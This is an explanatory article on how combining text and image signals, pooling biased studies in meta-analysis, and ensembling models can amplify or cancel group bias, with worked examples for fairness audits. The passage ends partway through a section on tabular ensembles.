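# Bias amplification and cancellation when text and image signals are combined, and what aggregation effects mean for fairness audits of multimodal models

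## What does it mean for combining text and images to amplify or cancel bias?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that uses more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text and images. When a model uses several modalities to judge people, the errors from each may affect one demographic group more than another. Combining the modalities amplifies bias if the difference between groups becomes larger than any single modality would produce, and cancels bias if the difference becomes smaller than any single modality would produce. Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before multimodal models existed, when they pooled several flawed estimates.

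In *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023) built FairCVtest, an experimental screening system that scores job applicants between 0 and 1. They assembled 24,000 synthetic applications, each with a photograph of a real face, a short biography from the web and a few competencies such as education, experience and languages. A neural network trained to recognise faces turns the photograph into 20 numbers, and a second network turns the biography into another set of numbers. A third network produces the score from both sets and the competencies. Gender is not an input, but the faces and pronouns reveal it.

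This arrangement is early fusion, in which one model learns jointly from the features of all modalities. In late fusion, each modality has its own model, and a rule combines their outputs. For example, a biography model might give an applicant 70 out of 100 and a photograph model 50, and the screen would average the two scores to 60. *Large Multimodal Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a survey, compares early fusion to combining ingredients before cooking and late fusion to asking several experts and then taking a vote.

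In gated fusion, the weight on each modality changes from one input to the next. If the photograph is blurred, the gate might put 90% of the weight on the biography, and the same applicant would score 68. *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes the Gated Multimodal Unit, which uses all the modalities together to compute a gate that sets how much each contributes to the combined features.

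Papers define early and late fusion differently. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) uses the terms as above, with early fusion combining features and late fusion combining predictions. *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques* uses "late embedding fusion" for a classifier that receives the joined outputs of separate encoders. That is early fusion by the definition here, because a single classifier learns from all the outputs together.

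### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is the average difference between an estimate and the true value, and a larger sample does not shrink it. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy for everyone is biased in this sense. In ordinary and legal usage, bias means treating groups unequally, which the scale does not do. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI*, reserve "bias" for systematic error and "fairness" for equality and justice.

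Psychological testing has a definition that joins them. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, count as bias any systematic error that affects distinct groups differently. For average scores, the connection is a line of arithmetic:

score gap = (true average of men − true average of women) + (statistical bias for men − statistical bias for women)

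Suppose the true averages are 60 for men and 55 for women, and a model overrates men by 1 point and underrates women by 3. It will report averages of 61 and 52. Of the 9-point gap, 5 points are real and 4 are error, and only the error is bias in the joined sense. Booth and colleagues give the example of a tape measure, which is working properly when it measures men as taller than women on average.

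The split requires knowing the true values. Peña and colleagues know them because they constructed them. They computed a "blind" score from competencies and professional background, with no term for gender, then produced a second version that subtracts a penalty from women's scores. A model that learns the penalised scores perfectly has no error against its training labels but a large error against the blind scores. A real employer usually has only the labels, in the form of past ratings by people who may have applied their own penalty.

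### Measuring a group gap

A group gap is the signed difference between two groups in a model's average score, error rate or selection rate. The choice of metric matters, so a claim about a gap has to name it. Every gap in the table is the value for men minus the value for women. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants the screen selects, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants it selects.

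| Metric | Formula | Value at equality |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | average score of men − average score of women | 0 |
| True-positive rate gap | TPR of men − TPR of women | 0 |
| False-positive rate gap | FPR of men − FPR of women | 0 |
| Selection-rate ratio | lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate | 1 |
| Standardised gap | score gap ÷ standard deviation of scores within a group | 0 |

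The selection-rate ratio has a legal threshold attached. Under US hiring guidelines that date from 1978, in the EEOC (2024) text (the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is the federal agency for job discrimination), a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact:

lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate < 0.8

A difference that falls short of the line can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and one that exceeds it may not count if the numbers are small. The guidelines may not last, though the ratio would remain a usable statistic without them. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' framework conflicts with Title VII, the employment discrimination statute. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate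 Impact Guidance* reported that the commission has since sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review.

Peña and colleagues used it on FairCVtest, selecting the top 1,000 of 4,800 applicants. The ratio was 0.93 after training on the blind scores and 0.37 after training on the penalised scores. With the penalised scores, women made up 27% of those selected, from a pool that was almost exactly half female.

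Passing one metric is no guarantee of passing another. Take 100 men, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 women, of whom 30 are. A screen selects 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in both groups:

| | Qualified and selected | Unqualified and selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56% |
| Women | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 38% |

Men and women have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. The selection-rate ratio is 38 ÷ 56, or 0.68, which fails the four-fifths rule. To pass without selecting fewer men, the screen would have to select seven more women. If all seven are unqualified, the false-positive rate for women rises to 30%. If it selects the six remaining qualified women and one unqualified woman, the true-positive rate for women rises to 100%. Either choice creates a gap in error rates between men and women.

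The same thing happens with real people. Booth and colleagues trained a model on the words, voices and facial movements of 511 students in mock video interviews, and compared its hireability scores with those of human raters. The model was about equally accurate for women and men, as measured by the correlation between its scores and the raters' (0.43 and 0.44), but its selection-rate ratio was 0.70, compared with 1.0 for the raters' own scores.

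The standardised gap in hireability also grew, from 0.11 in the human ratings to 0.37 in the predictions. The model may have added bias, but the rise could also come from a narrower spread in its predictions, because the standardised gap is the raw gap divided by the spread. Predictions usually vary less than the ratings a model learns from. If these varied about 30% as much as the ratings, the standardised gap would rise by this amount even if the raw gap stayed the same. Standardised gaps are useful for comparing models that score on different scales, but interpreting them also requires the raw gaps.

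### Amplification, cancellation and the results in between

A unimodal gap is the group gap of a model that uses one modality, and the fused gap is that of the model that combines them. An auditor can compute the unimodal gaps from the component scores if the system uses late fusion. An early-fusion system has no separate biography score, so someone has to train a text-only model and a photograph-only model for the comparison, and the gaps they measure will depend somewhat on how they train them.

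Write T, P and F for the text, photograph and fused gaps on one metric, all measured the same way round, and |T| for the size of T without its sign. Then:

- **Amplification:** |F| is larger than both |T| and |P|.
- **Cancellation:** |F| is smaller than both |T| and |P|.
- **Intermediate result:** |F| lies between the smaller and the larger of |T| and |P|.

Amplification and cancellation depend on the relative sizes of the gaps, but an audit also needs to record the direction of each text and image gap. For example, two late-fusion screens might each average a biography score and a photograph score. In the first, the biography model favours men by 6 points and the photograph model favours men by 4. Averaging the scores averages the gaps, so the fused gap is 5 points in favour of men, an intermediate result. In the second, the biography model also favours men by 6 points, but the photograph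 model favours women by 4, so the gaps partly cancel and the fused gap is 1 point in favour of men. An auditor who recorded only absolute values would have 6 and 4 for both screens and could not tell that one of them was capable of cancelling.

Text and image gaps with opposite signs can offset each other, but not always enough to produce cancellation. Gaps of +10 and −2, for example, average to +4, which is intermediate. Cancellation can also occur without offsetting, as when an early-fusion model has a gap of +1 even though both unimodal gaps favour men. This might happen because the competencies gave the model a better basis for its predictions. Cancellation is defined by the outcome, and the signs of the unimodal gaps give a first clue to its cause.

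The usual selection-rate ratio doesn't show which group a model favours. Because it always divides the lower rate by the higher, a biography model that favours men and a photograph model that favours women can both score 0.75. Anyone testing for amplification should use the difference in selection rates, or always keep the same group in the numerator.

Cancellation is also less reassuring than a small fused gap suggests. In the second screen above, neither component has improved. Women still lose points on their biographies and men on their photographs, and an applicant with a strong case in only one modality may be worse off than before. Under what the EEOC text of the 1978 guidelines calls the "bottom line", enforcement agencies will not usually expect an employer to evaluate the components of a selection process if the total process shows no adverse impact. Two badly skewed models can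 therefore pass together in a late-fusion screen.

### Larger than what?

The definitions above set a fused model against models of its separate modalities. Much of the literature on "bias amplification" uses a different yardstick, the data that the model learned from. The term goes back to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who worked with photographs labelled by activity and by the gender of the person doing it. For each activity they computed a bias score:

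bias score of an activity towards a group = cases of the activity with that group ÷ cases of the activity with any group

Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs and 84% in the model's predictions, so the bias score rose by 0.18. The mean increase was 0.05, calculated by adding up the changes for every pairing of activity and gender that started above one half, then dividing by the number of activities. The model exaggerated a pattern in its training labels with images as its only input, so the amplification did not come from combining modalities.

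Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that this measure could point the wrong way when one group outnumbers the other. In the COCO photograph collection men appear in 56% of pictures with ovens, so the 2017 formula treats ovens as male. Yet men make up about 71% of the people in the collection, and relative to that share ovens lean female. Their replacement conditions on the group:

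change = P(model predicts the task, given the group) − P(task occurs in the data, given the group)

The sign of the change flips when the group and the task occur together less often than chance would predict, and the measure averages over all groups and tasks. Suppose 30 of 40 women in a dataset are painting, and 10 of 40 men are. If a model labels 90% of the women as painting and labels the men correctly, the change is 0.15 for women and 0 for men, which averages to an amplification of 0.075. A companion measure swaps the roles, using predictions of the group conditioned on the task. *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023) applies the metric to models that take both text and images, where a negative value means that predictions are less biased than the data.

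Against this baseline, a model that exactly reproduces the bias in an unfair dataset scores zero. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that predicting a label at different rates for men and women counts as amplification only if the rates differ from those in the training data. Wang and Russakovsky show that this measure can miss large disparities, using COMPAS, a risk score from US criminal justice. COMPAS has almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, but its false-positive rates differ widely between racial groups at every realistic threshold.

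They also show how much the result depends on the reference data. FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, supplied pronouns for people in various occupations. For the same outputs, its amplification was 0.137 when measured against an even split of "he" and "she", 0.037 against English Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US labour statistics.

Multimodal language models typically add image processing to an existing language model, so a third, newer yardstick is whether the combined system shows more bias than the language model inside it. *Melange* (2026) makes a closely related comparison across 23 models. It scores fairness as the share of answers to ambiguous questions that stay neutral, such as "cannot tell". The paper's "text-to-vision gap" is the score on images minus the score on a text-only benchmark, so a negative value means a loss of fairness. One weakness of this scoring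 is that "cannot tell" gets full credit even when the model failed to make out the picture.

Whether a system amplifies or cancels bias can depend on the measure used. The three hiring screens below are invented, and their score gaps are given in points as men's scores minus women's. In each, the text model is the language model on which the fused system is built.

| Screen | Text | Photograph | Training labels | Fused | Against the unimodal models | Against the training labels | Against the language model |
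|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +3 | +6 | +4 | Amplification | Smaller | Larger |
| B | +4 | +10 | +5 | +7 | Intermediate | Larger | Larger |
| C | +6 | −4 | 0 | +1 | Cancellation | Larger | Smaller |

Screen A is what one might expect when past raters penalised women and each modality only partly reveals gender. Either model alone can reproduce some of the penalty, and the two together reproduce more of it, though still less than the raters applied. Screen C cancels most of its components' errors but still has a gap that its training labels did not have.

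## When does pooling biased studies reduce their bias?

Medical researchers often have several studies of the same treatment, none of them large or free of flaws. A meta-analysis combines the studies' estimates into one. Its simplest form, the fixed-effect meta-analysis, assumes that all the studies measure the same true effect and that their estimates differ only by chance. It averages the estimates and keeps each study's patients separate, since merging the patient records can even reverse an effect. The calculation has four steps:

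1. Take each study's estimate, y, and its standard error, s, which is the typical size of its chance error.
2. Give the study a weight of w = 1/s², so that halving the standard error quadruples the weight.
3. Multiply each estimate by its weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights. This is the pooled estimate.
4. Divide 1 by the square root of the sum of the weights. This is the pooled standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

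In 2002 the UK's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) recommended routine anti-D injections for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. The injections protect against sensitisation, in which the mother's body makes antibodies that can harm a baby in a later pregnancy. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of the two studies NICE mainly relied on. Each result is an odds ratio, the odds of sensitisation with the injections divided by the odds without them, so a value below 1 favours the injections. Analysts pool the logarithms of odds ratios, then convert the pooled value back to an odds ratio.

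The larger study had a log odds ratio of −0.83 and a squared standard error (variance) of 0.12, which gives it a weight of 8.3. The smaller study had a log odds ratio of −1.39 and a variance of 0.31, which gives it a weight of 3.2.

pooled log odds ratio = (8.3 × −0.83 + 3.2 × −1.39) ÷ (8.3 + 3.2) = −0.99

pooled standard error = 1 ÷ √(8.3 + 3.2) = 0.29

Converting back gives an odds ratio of 0.37, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.66. NICE's own figures were 0.37, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.65. None of the four steps accounts for the quality of either study's design.

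### A shared bias does not shrink

Suppose each study has a statistical bias, b. The pooled estimate then has a bias too, and it is the weighted average of theirs:

pooled bias = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … )

A pooled average can never be more biased than the most biased study in it. But if every study has the same bias, the average has that bias too, however many studies there are. The weights don't correct for bias because they depend only on chance error, so a large, badly designed study gets more weight than a small, careful one.

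The table shows what happens as an analyst pools more studies that each have a standard error of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. Typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

| Studies pooled | Bias | Standard error | Half-width of 95% interval | Typical total error | Intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 92% |
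| 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 65% |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 11% |

Pooling halves the estimate's typical error but makes its interval less reliable. With one study, the bias is small relative to the chance error, so the interval is nearly as reliable as it should be. With forty studies, the interval extends only 0.06 either side of an estimate that is off by 0.1 on average, so it usually misses the true value.

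### When the biases differ between studies

Bias varies from study to study. Let the biases have mean m and variance t², and let r be the correlation between any two of them. When r is zero or positive, each study's bias can be written as the sum of three parts: the constant m, a random part shared by all the studies, with variance r·t², and a random part specific to that study, with variance (1 − r)·t².

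Now average the biases of K studies with equal weights. The variance of their sum contains K variances of t² and K(K − 1) covariances of r·t². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

variance of average bias = [K·t² + K(K − 1)·r·t²] ÷ K² = t²(1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K

The right-hand side can also be written as r·t² + (1 − r)·t² ÷ K. More studies shrink the second term towards zero and leave the first alone, so the variance has a floor of r·t². The mean, m, is the same for any number of studies. With t = 0.1, the standard deviation of the average bias falls as follows:

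| Studies averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| 40 | 0.016 | 0.056 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.055 |

A correlation of 0.3 may look modest, but with it an unlimited number of studies does no better than about three independent ones.

Pooling therefore removes bias reliably only if the biases centre on zero (m = 0) and are independent of one another (r = 0). Using independent samples does not ensure either condition. If forty research teams weigh separate groups of people, their chance errors are independent, but if they all use a model of bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy, the average is still two kilograms too high.

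Medical trials appear to fail both conditions. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, cite an examination of 228 meta-analyses in which poor randomisation and a lack of blinding were associated with treatment effects about 10% too large on average. Flawed trials thus tend to err in the same direction, so m is not zero. As for r, Turner and colleagues expect biases to be positively correlated across trials. Five of the eight anti-D studies they analysed compared treated women with women from an earlier period. If sensitisation was already becoming rarer as general care improved, all five would overstate the benefit of the injections.

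Even under ideal conditions, averaging two sources reduces the expected size of the bias by less than a third. If a bias is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation t, its expected size, ignoring the sign, is 0.80t. Averaging two independent biases of this kind reduces the standard deviation to t ÷ √2, or 0.71t, and the expected size to 0.56t. Half the time the two biases have the same sign, and the average is then no better than the less biased source alone. A system that combines text and images has only two sources to average. An ensemble can average many models, but the floor applies to it as well.

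### Agreement between studies is weak evidence

Most meta-analysts already use a random-effects model to allow for differences between studies. The model adds a between-study variance, τ², to the variance of each estimate, which widens the interval and makes the weights more equal. Analysts estimate τ² from how much the results disagree beyond what chance would explain.

This captures any real differences in the effect and the part of the bias that varies from study to study, but not the part that the studies share. In the coverage example, the forty studies' results would differ no more than chance predicts, so τ² would be near zero and the interval would stay almost as narrow as before. *Use of a random effects meta‐analysis in the design and analysis of a new clinical trial* notes that the random-effects mean is a biased estimate of the target when errors are systematic. *Bayesian workflow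 for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis* (2025) describes systematic bias as a harder problem than variation between studies, for which random-effects models are the routine treatment.

No analysis of the estimates alone can separate a shared bias from the true effect, so doing this requires information from outside the studies. A true effect of 0.5 with no bias produces the same results as a true effect of 0.4 with a shared bias of 0.1. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (2025) describes a newer model that estimates the probability that each study is biased, but even this model has to assume that the biases come from a distribution with a common mean.

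### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Researchers often dealt with flawed studies by scoring their quality and giving the poor ones less weight. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland criticised this practice. Turner and colleagues set out the objections: many items in a quality score may have nothing to do with bias, and the score doesn't account for the direction of the bias. If ten studies all overstate an effect, reweighting them still produces an overstatement.

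Greenland's alternative is multiple-bias modelling. The analyst builds a separate model for each source of error, such as unmeasured differences between groups, people who decline to take part and mistakes in recording exposure. A simulation then repeatedly draws plausible values for all these errors together and adjusts the estimate each time. The spread of the adjusted estimates reflects uncertainty about bias as well as chance. Greenland applied this to studies of household magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia, and concluded that conventional studies had added less and less since the early 1990s, as one would expect in a field close to its floor.

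Turner and colleagues designed a simpler version for routine use. The analysts first write down the exact question, specifying the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. For each study, they then describe an idealised version with no flaws in its conduct. Differences between the real study and the idealised one are internal biases, and differences between the idealised study and the question are external biases. Assessors work through a checklist for each study. For each bias, they mark the range of apparent effects it might produce if the treatment did nothing. They choose a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the bias's actual effect as to miss it.

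The ranges give the total bias of each study a mean, μ, and a variance, σ². The adjustment uses both:

adjusted estimate = y − μ

adjusted variance = s² + σ²

*Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative* (2012), a follow-up on the same treatment, gives an example range of 0.4 to 0.8, which an assessor might mark for a study that compares treated women with women from an earlier period. On the log scale, this is a mean of −0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The smaller of NICE's two studies had this design. Applying the example range to it would move its odds ratio from 0.25 to 0.44 and raise its variance from 0.31 to 0.43, cutting its weight by more than a quarter. The same uncertainty would raise the larger study's variance from 0.12 to 0.24, halving its weight. More precise studies lose a larger share of their weight, and adding patients cannot raise a study's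 weight above 1/σ².

The actual adjustment covered eight studies, only one of them a randomised trial. Four assessors, the paper's own authors, judged two types of bias. An additive bias doesn't depend on the size of the treatment's effect, for example when the treated and untreated women come from different populations. A proportional bias grows with the effect, for example when a study used a higher dose than the one NICE was considering.

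| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Additive biases only | 0.29 | 0.14 to 0.57 |
| All biases | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.56 |

The adjustment hardly changed the estimate but almost tripled its variance, much as losing about 60% of the cases of sensitisation would. The whole interval stayed well below 1, so the evidence still favoured the injections. The between-study variance fell from 0.05 to zero, partly because the adjusted estimates were closer together and partly because each was less certain.

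Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. The method treats the biases of different studies as independent, so they average out as in the r = 0 column above. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if the biases were positively correlated, the studies should get even less weight.

In *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors*, Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009) take the size of the bias from past meta-analyses instead of from assessors. They derive a limit on how much information high-risk studies can provide, because the average bias of such studies is not known exactly and the bias varies between meta-analyses. Adding more high-risk studies to the current analysis removes neither uncertainty. This is the same kind of floor as r·t², and here it follows from a model that analysts fit to real trials.

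### How good are the guesses?

Subtracting an estimated bias helps only if the estimate is roughly right. If an assessor gets the direction wrong, the adjustment moves the result further from the truth. The panels are also small. *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions* used the same method to study stockpiles of influenza drugs and corrected its evidence with the median beliefs of five reviewers.

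In the anti-D analysis, three of the four assessors' judgements led to pooled odds ratios of 0.25 or 0.26. The fourth's led to 0.31, mostly because of a disagreement about one study. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but the four were co-authors who had read the same papers and agreed on the checklists before marking their ranges, so their errors may be correlated too.

*Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases affecting randomized trials within meta-analyses* (2020) offers a more independent check. For each meta-analysis it used, the study took the two trials that a statistical model rated most and least biased, then obtained an opinion on which was more biased. Agreement was only moderate, even though these pairs should have been the easiest to tell apart. The model can also be wrong, so the result doesn't settle whether the model or the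 opinions were mistaken when they disagreed.

Rhodes and colleagues combined expert opinion with data on bias in past trials. They recruited 12 assessors with experience of judging trials and showed them how biased past trials with similar flaws had been. Opinions formed without this information varied the most. Three ways of combining the opinions with the past data gave similar results in two test cases. Past data can inform a guess about a common flaw such as poor randomisation, but they offer little help with external biases, which depend on the particular question.

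### Choosing sources with different biases

Meta-analysis pools similar studies, whereas triangulation combines dissimilar ones. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define triangulation as combining results from several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. In the terms used above, the aim is to choose sources for which r is close to zero or negative. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (2024) stresses that researchers should choose these sources in advance, rather than just collect existing studies.

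Studies with opposite biases are especially useful together. Suppose researchers ask bowel cancer patients about their past to find out whether some habit causes the disease. If they compare the patients with healthy people, the estimated effect will probably be too high, because patients tend to over-report things they believe to be harmful. If they compare them with patients who have other cancers, the estimate may be too low, because the habit might cause those cancers as well. If the biases do run in these directions, then apart from chance error the truth lies between the two estimates, even if nobody knows how large either bias is. The average of the two is correct only if the biases are the same size.

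Lawlor and colleagues make a judgement about cause and effect without pooling the results into a single number. Pooling assumes that every estimate is unbiased, and they choose approaches because they expect some to be biased.

Their clearest case is whether breastfeeding makes children slimmer. British data suggest that it does, but better-off mothers in Britain breastfeed more, which could produce the same pattern. In five poorer countries, where wealthier mothers breastfed no more than others, or less, the association disappeared. A trial of 17,046 mothers in Belarus promoted breastfeeding to half of them. This changed how they fed their babies but made no difference to the children's body mass index at six or eleven. If the programme had also led mothers to adopt healthier habits, that would have made breastfeeding look better, so this bias can't explain the lack of an effect. They also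 checked an outcome that breastfeeding could hardly influence, whether pigeons had got into the child's home. Breastfed children were less likely to be obese at seven and, to the same degree, less likely to live in such a home.

Triangulation also involves guesswork, because it needs the direction of each bias. In another of the paper's examples, three approaches estimated how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. Long-term observational studies and drug trials were expected to exaggerate the effect, and a method based on inherited genetic differences was expected to have little bias. The genetic method should therefore have given the smallest estimate, but it gave the largest. The paper attributes this to duration, since genes affect blood pressure for a lifetime, while the trials lasted under five years on average. This explanation is plausible, but an analyst who had used the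 expected directions of bias to correct the estimates would have pushed the three results further apart.

Different methods can also share a bias through their data. *Triangulation in biomedical research* (2025) gives the example of a data source that records the outcome wrongly, which can bias several methods in the same direction. A text model and an image model that learn from the same penalised ratings of job applicants have this problem.

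## Does averaging many models make outcomes more equal across groups?

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models that do the same task. A deep ensemble is made of neural networks, usually with the same design and training data. The networks differ because each one starts from random settings and sees the examples in a random order. The ensemble averages their outputs or takes a majority vote. Engineers mostly use ensembles to improve accuracy, but several research teams have tested whether they also narrow the gaps between demographic groups.

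### Why ensembles work

Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed in the mid-1990s that an averaged prediction obeys an exact equation, now called the ambiguity decomposition:

squared error of the ensemble = average squared error of the members − average squared distance between each member and the ensemble

The last term, the ambiguity, measures how much the members disagree. Suppose an applicant deserves a score of 60 and two models give 62 and 70. Their squared errors are 4 and 100, which average 52. The ensemble's score is 66, so each member is 4 points away from it and the ambiguity is 16. The ensemble's squared error is 52 − 16, or 36, which is lower than the members' average but much higher than the better model's error of 4. If both models had given 66, the ambiguity would be zero and averaging them would change nothing.

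The equation holds for every case, so it also holds on average within any group of cases. Suppose the members' average squared error is 50 for women and 30 for men. If the ambiguity is 20 for women and 5 for men, the ensemble's errors are 30 and 25, and the gap falls from 20 to 5. If the ambiguity is instead 5 for women and 20 for men, the errors are 45 and 10, and the gap grows to 35. Averaging lowers the error for both groups in both examples, but it does so more for the group with more disagreement among the members.

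Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, worked out what to expect before training the models. In the entry *Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition* in the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining*, the formula for T models is:

expected squared error = (average bias)² + (1/T) × average variance + (1 − 1/T) × average covariance

Variance is how much a model's prediction changes from one training run to the next, and covariance is how far the predictions of two models change together. A single model with a bias of 3 and a variance of 16 has an expected squared error of 25. If each pair of models has a covariance of 4, averaging five models lowers the error to 15.4 and averaging twenty lowers it to 13.6, but no number of models can lower it below 13, the sum of the squared bias (9) and the covariance (4). Pooled studies with correlated biases have the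 same kind of limit. The covariance term vanishes if the models learn from independent data sets, as *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* notes, but the bias term remains.

Averaging scores also averages the score gaps, as in the late-fusion screens, so a gap that all the members share stays the same size. Averaging can still change who gets selected, because selection depends on which scores cross a threshold. The ambiguity decomposition doesn't cover thresholding. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often cite the decomposition as the reason all ensembles work, although it applies only to squared error and averaged predictions.

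### From scores to decisions

*On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) studies an ensemble that picks one member at random to decide each case. If every member accepts men and women at the same rate, the ensemble does too, because its acceptance rate for each group is the average of the members' rates. Equal true-positive rates carry over in the same way, but equal precision, the share of accepted applicants who are qualified, need not, because each member accepts a different set of people.

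Random selection can even make a fair ensemble out of unfair members. In one of the paper's examples, one classifier accepts two-thirds of women and no men, and another accepts one-third of men and no women. An ensemble that randomly uses the first classifier a third of the time and the second the rest of the time accepts two-ninths of each group.

Voting and thresholding don't preserve equal rates. In another of the paper's examples, two classifiers each accept half of the men and half of the women. They accept the same men but opposite halves of the women. Picking a classifier at random gives both groups a 50% acceptance rate. Averaging the two decisions, with an acceptance counted as 1 and a rejection as 0, gives half of the men a score of 1 and the other half 0, but gives every woman 0.5. A threshold of "more than 0.5" then accepts half of the men and no women, while "at least 0.5" accepts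 half of the men and all the women.

A majority vote can create a gap between groups even when an odd number of voters prevents ties. Suppose three classifiers accept the same third of men, but each accepts a different third of women. The majority vote accepts a third of the men and no women. If the classifiers instead accept the same two-thirds of men, and each rejects a different third of women, the vote accepts two-thirds of the men and every woman. In both cases, each classifier accepts men and women at the same rate, so the gap comes entirely from how the classifiers' decisions overlap.

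### Experiments with conflicting results

The most optimistic evidence comes from Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*. They trained 20 networks of the same design to sort small photographs into classes, then compared the ensemble with a single network on the ten classes where the single network did best and the ten where it did worst. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Photographs | Network design | Ten best classes, single → ensemble | Ten worst classes, single → ensemble |
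|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | ResNet9 | 90.8 → 92.2 | 51.3 → 58.4 |
| CIFAR100 | VGG16 | 91.5 → 92.9 | 44.4 → 57.3 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet9 | 82.8 → 86.7 | 15.2 → 23.6 |
| TinyImageNet | VGG16 | 89.2 → 90.3 | 26.2 → 38.7 |

Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept improving in ensembles of up to 50. Some of that gain may be a selection effect, because Ko and colleagues chose the worst classes by one network's results. A class on which one network happened to do badly would probably do better in another single network, even without ensembling.

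These classes are also kinds of object, so the results provide little direct evidence about demographic groups. One of the paper's tests does involve gender. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a 20-network ensemble raised the accuracy of hair colour predictions for blond men, a rare group in the training data, from 9.4% to 21.8%. This was a large improvement, but the ensemble still misclassified nearly four in five blond men.

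In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) tested demographic groups more systematically, again with 20 networks. In a synthetic medical task, men made up 20% of the training data, and 40% of the women's training labels were wrong. The ensemble raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3% and cut the gap between men and women from 1.9 points to almost zero. On CelebA, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for men, who started lower, and by 0.7 for women, which narrowed the gap by 0.8 points. Changing the training data from an even split to 80% men narrowed the gap by 3.4 points, about four times as much.

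They also trained networks to detect lung opacity in CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, using a training set that was 60% female. A single network was less accurate for women. As the ensemble grew, accuracy for women rose enough to nearly close the gap at three networks and then reverse it.

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained 1,000 networks, built ensembles of ten, and measured 15 combinations of task and demographic group. For the facial tasks, networks trained on FairFace predicted age, gender or race and were tested on both FairFace and UTKFace. On CheXpert, the task was to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding. The table shows how much ensembling changed the gap, in percentage points, for six of the 15 combinations. A positive number means the gap grew.

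| Test data | Prediction | Groups | Selection-rate gap | True-positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Age | Men and women | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| FairFace | Age | White and non-white | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| FairFace | Gender | Young and old | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| UTKFace | Age | Men and women | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| UTKFace | Race | Young and old | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| CheXpert | No finding | Young and old | +0.1 | +0.8 |

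Accuracy rose on every facial task, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Gaps changed little in many of the 15 combinations and shrank in some, but the largest changes were increases. In the FairFace age task, the ensemble raised the true-positive rate for men and left it unchanged for women. It lowered the false-positive rate for both, so neither group lost accuracy.

Tabular data give a third picture. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles*, ran four types of ensemble on 13 datasets with between 118 and 48,842 rows:

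- **Bagging** trains up to 100 decision trees on random subsets of the data.
- **Boosting** trains up to 500 trees in sequence, each concentrating on earlier mistakes.
- **Voting** takes a vote among four different kinds of model.
- **Stacking** feeds the outputs of four models into a further model, which learns how to combine them.

For each dataset, they rescaled the selection-rate ratios to run from 0 for the least fair result to 1 for the fairest, then averaged over the datasets. They did the same for volatility, which is how much the ratio varied across different splits of the data. They used no method to reduce bias here.

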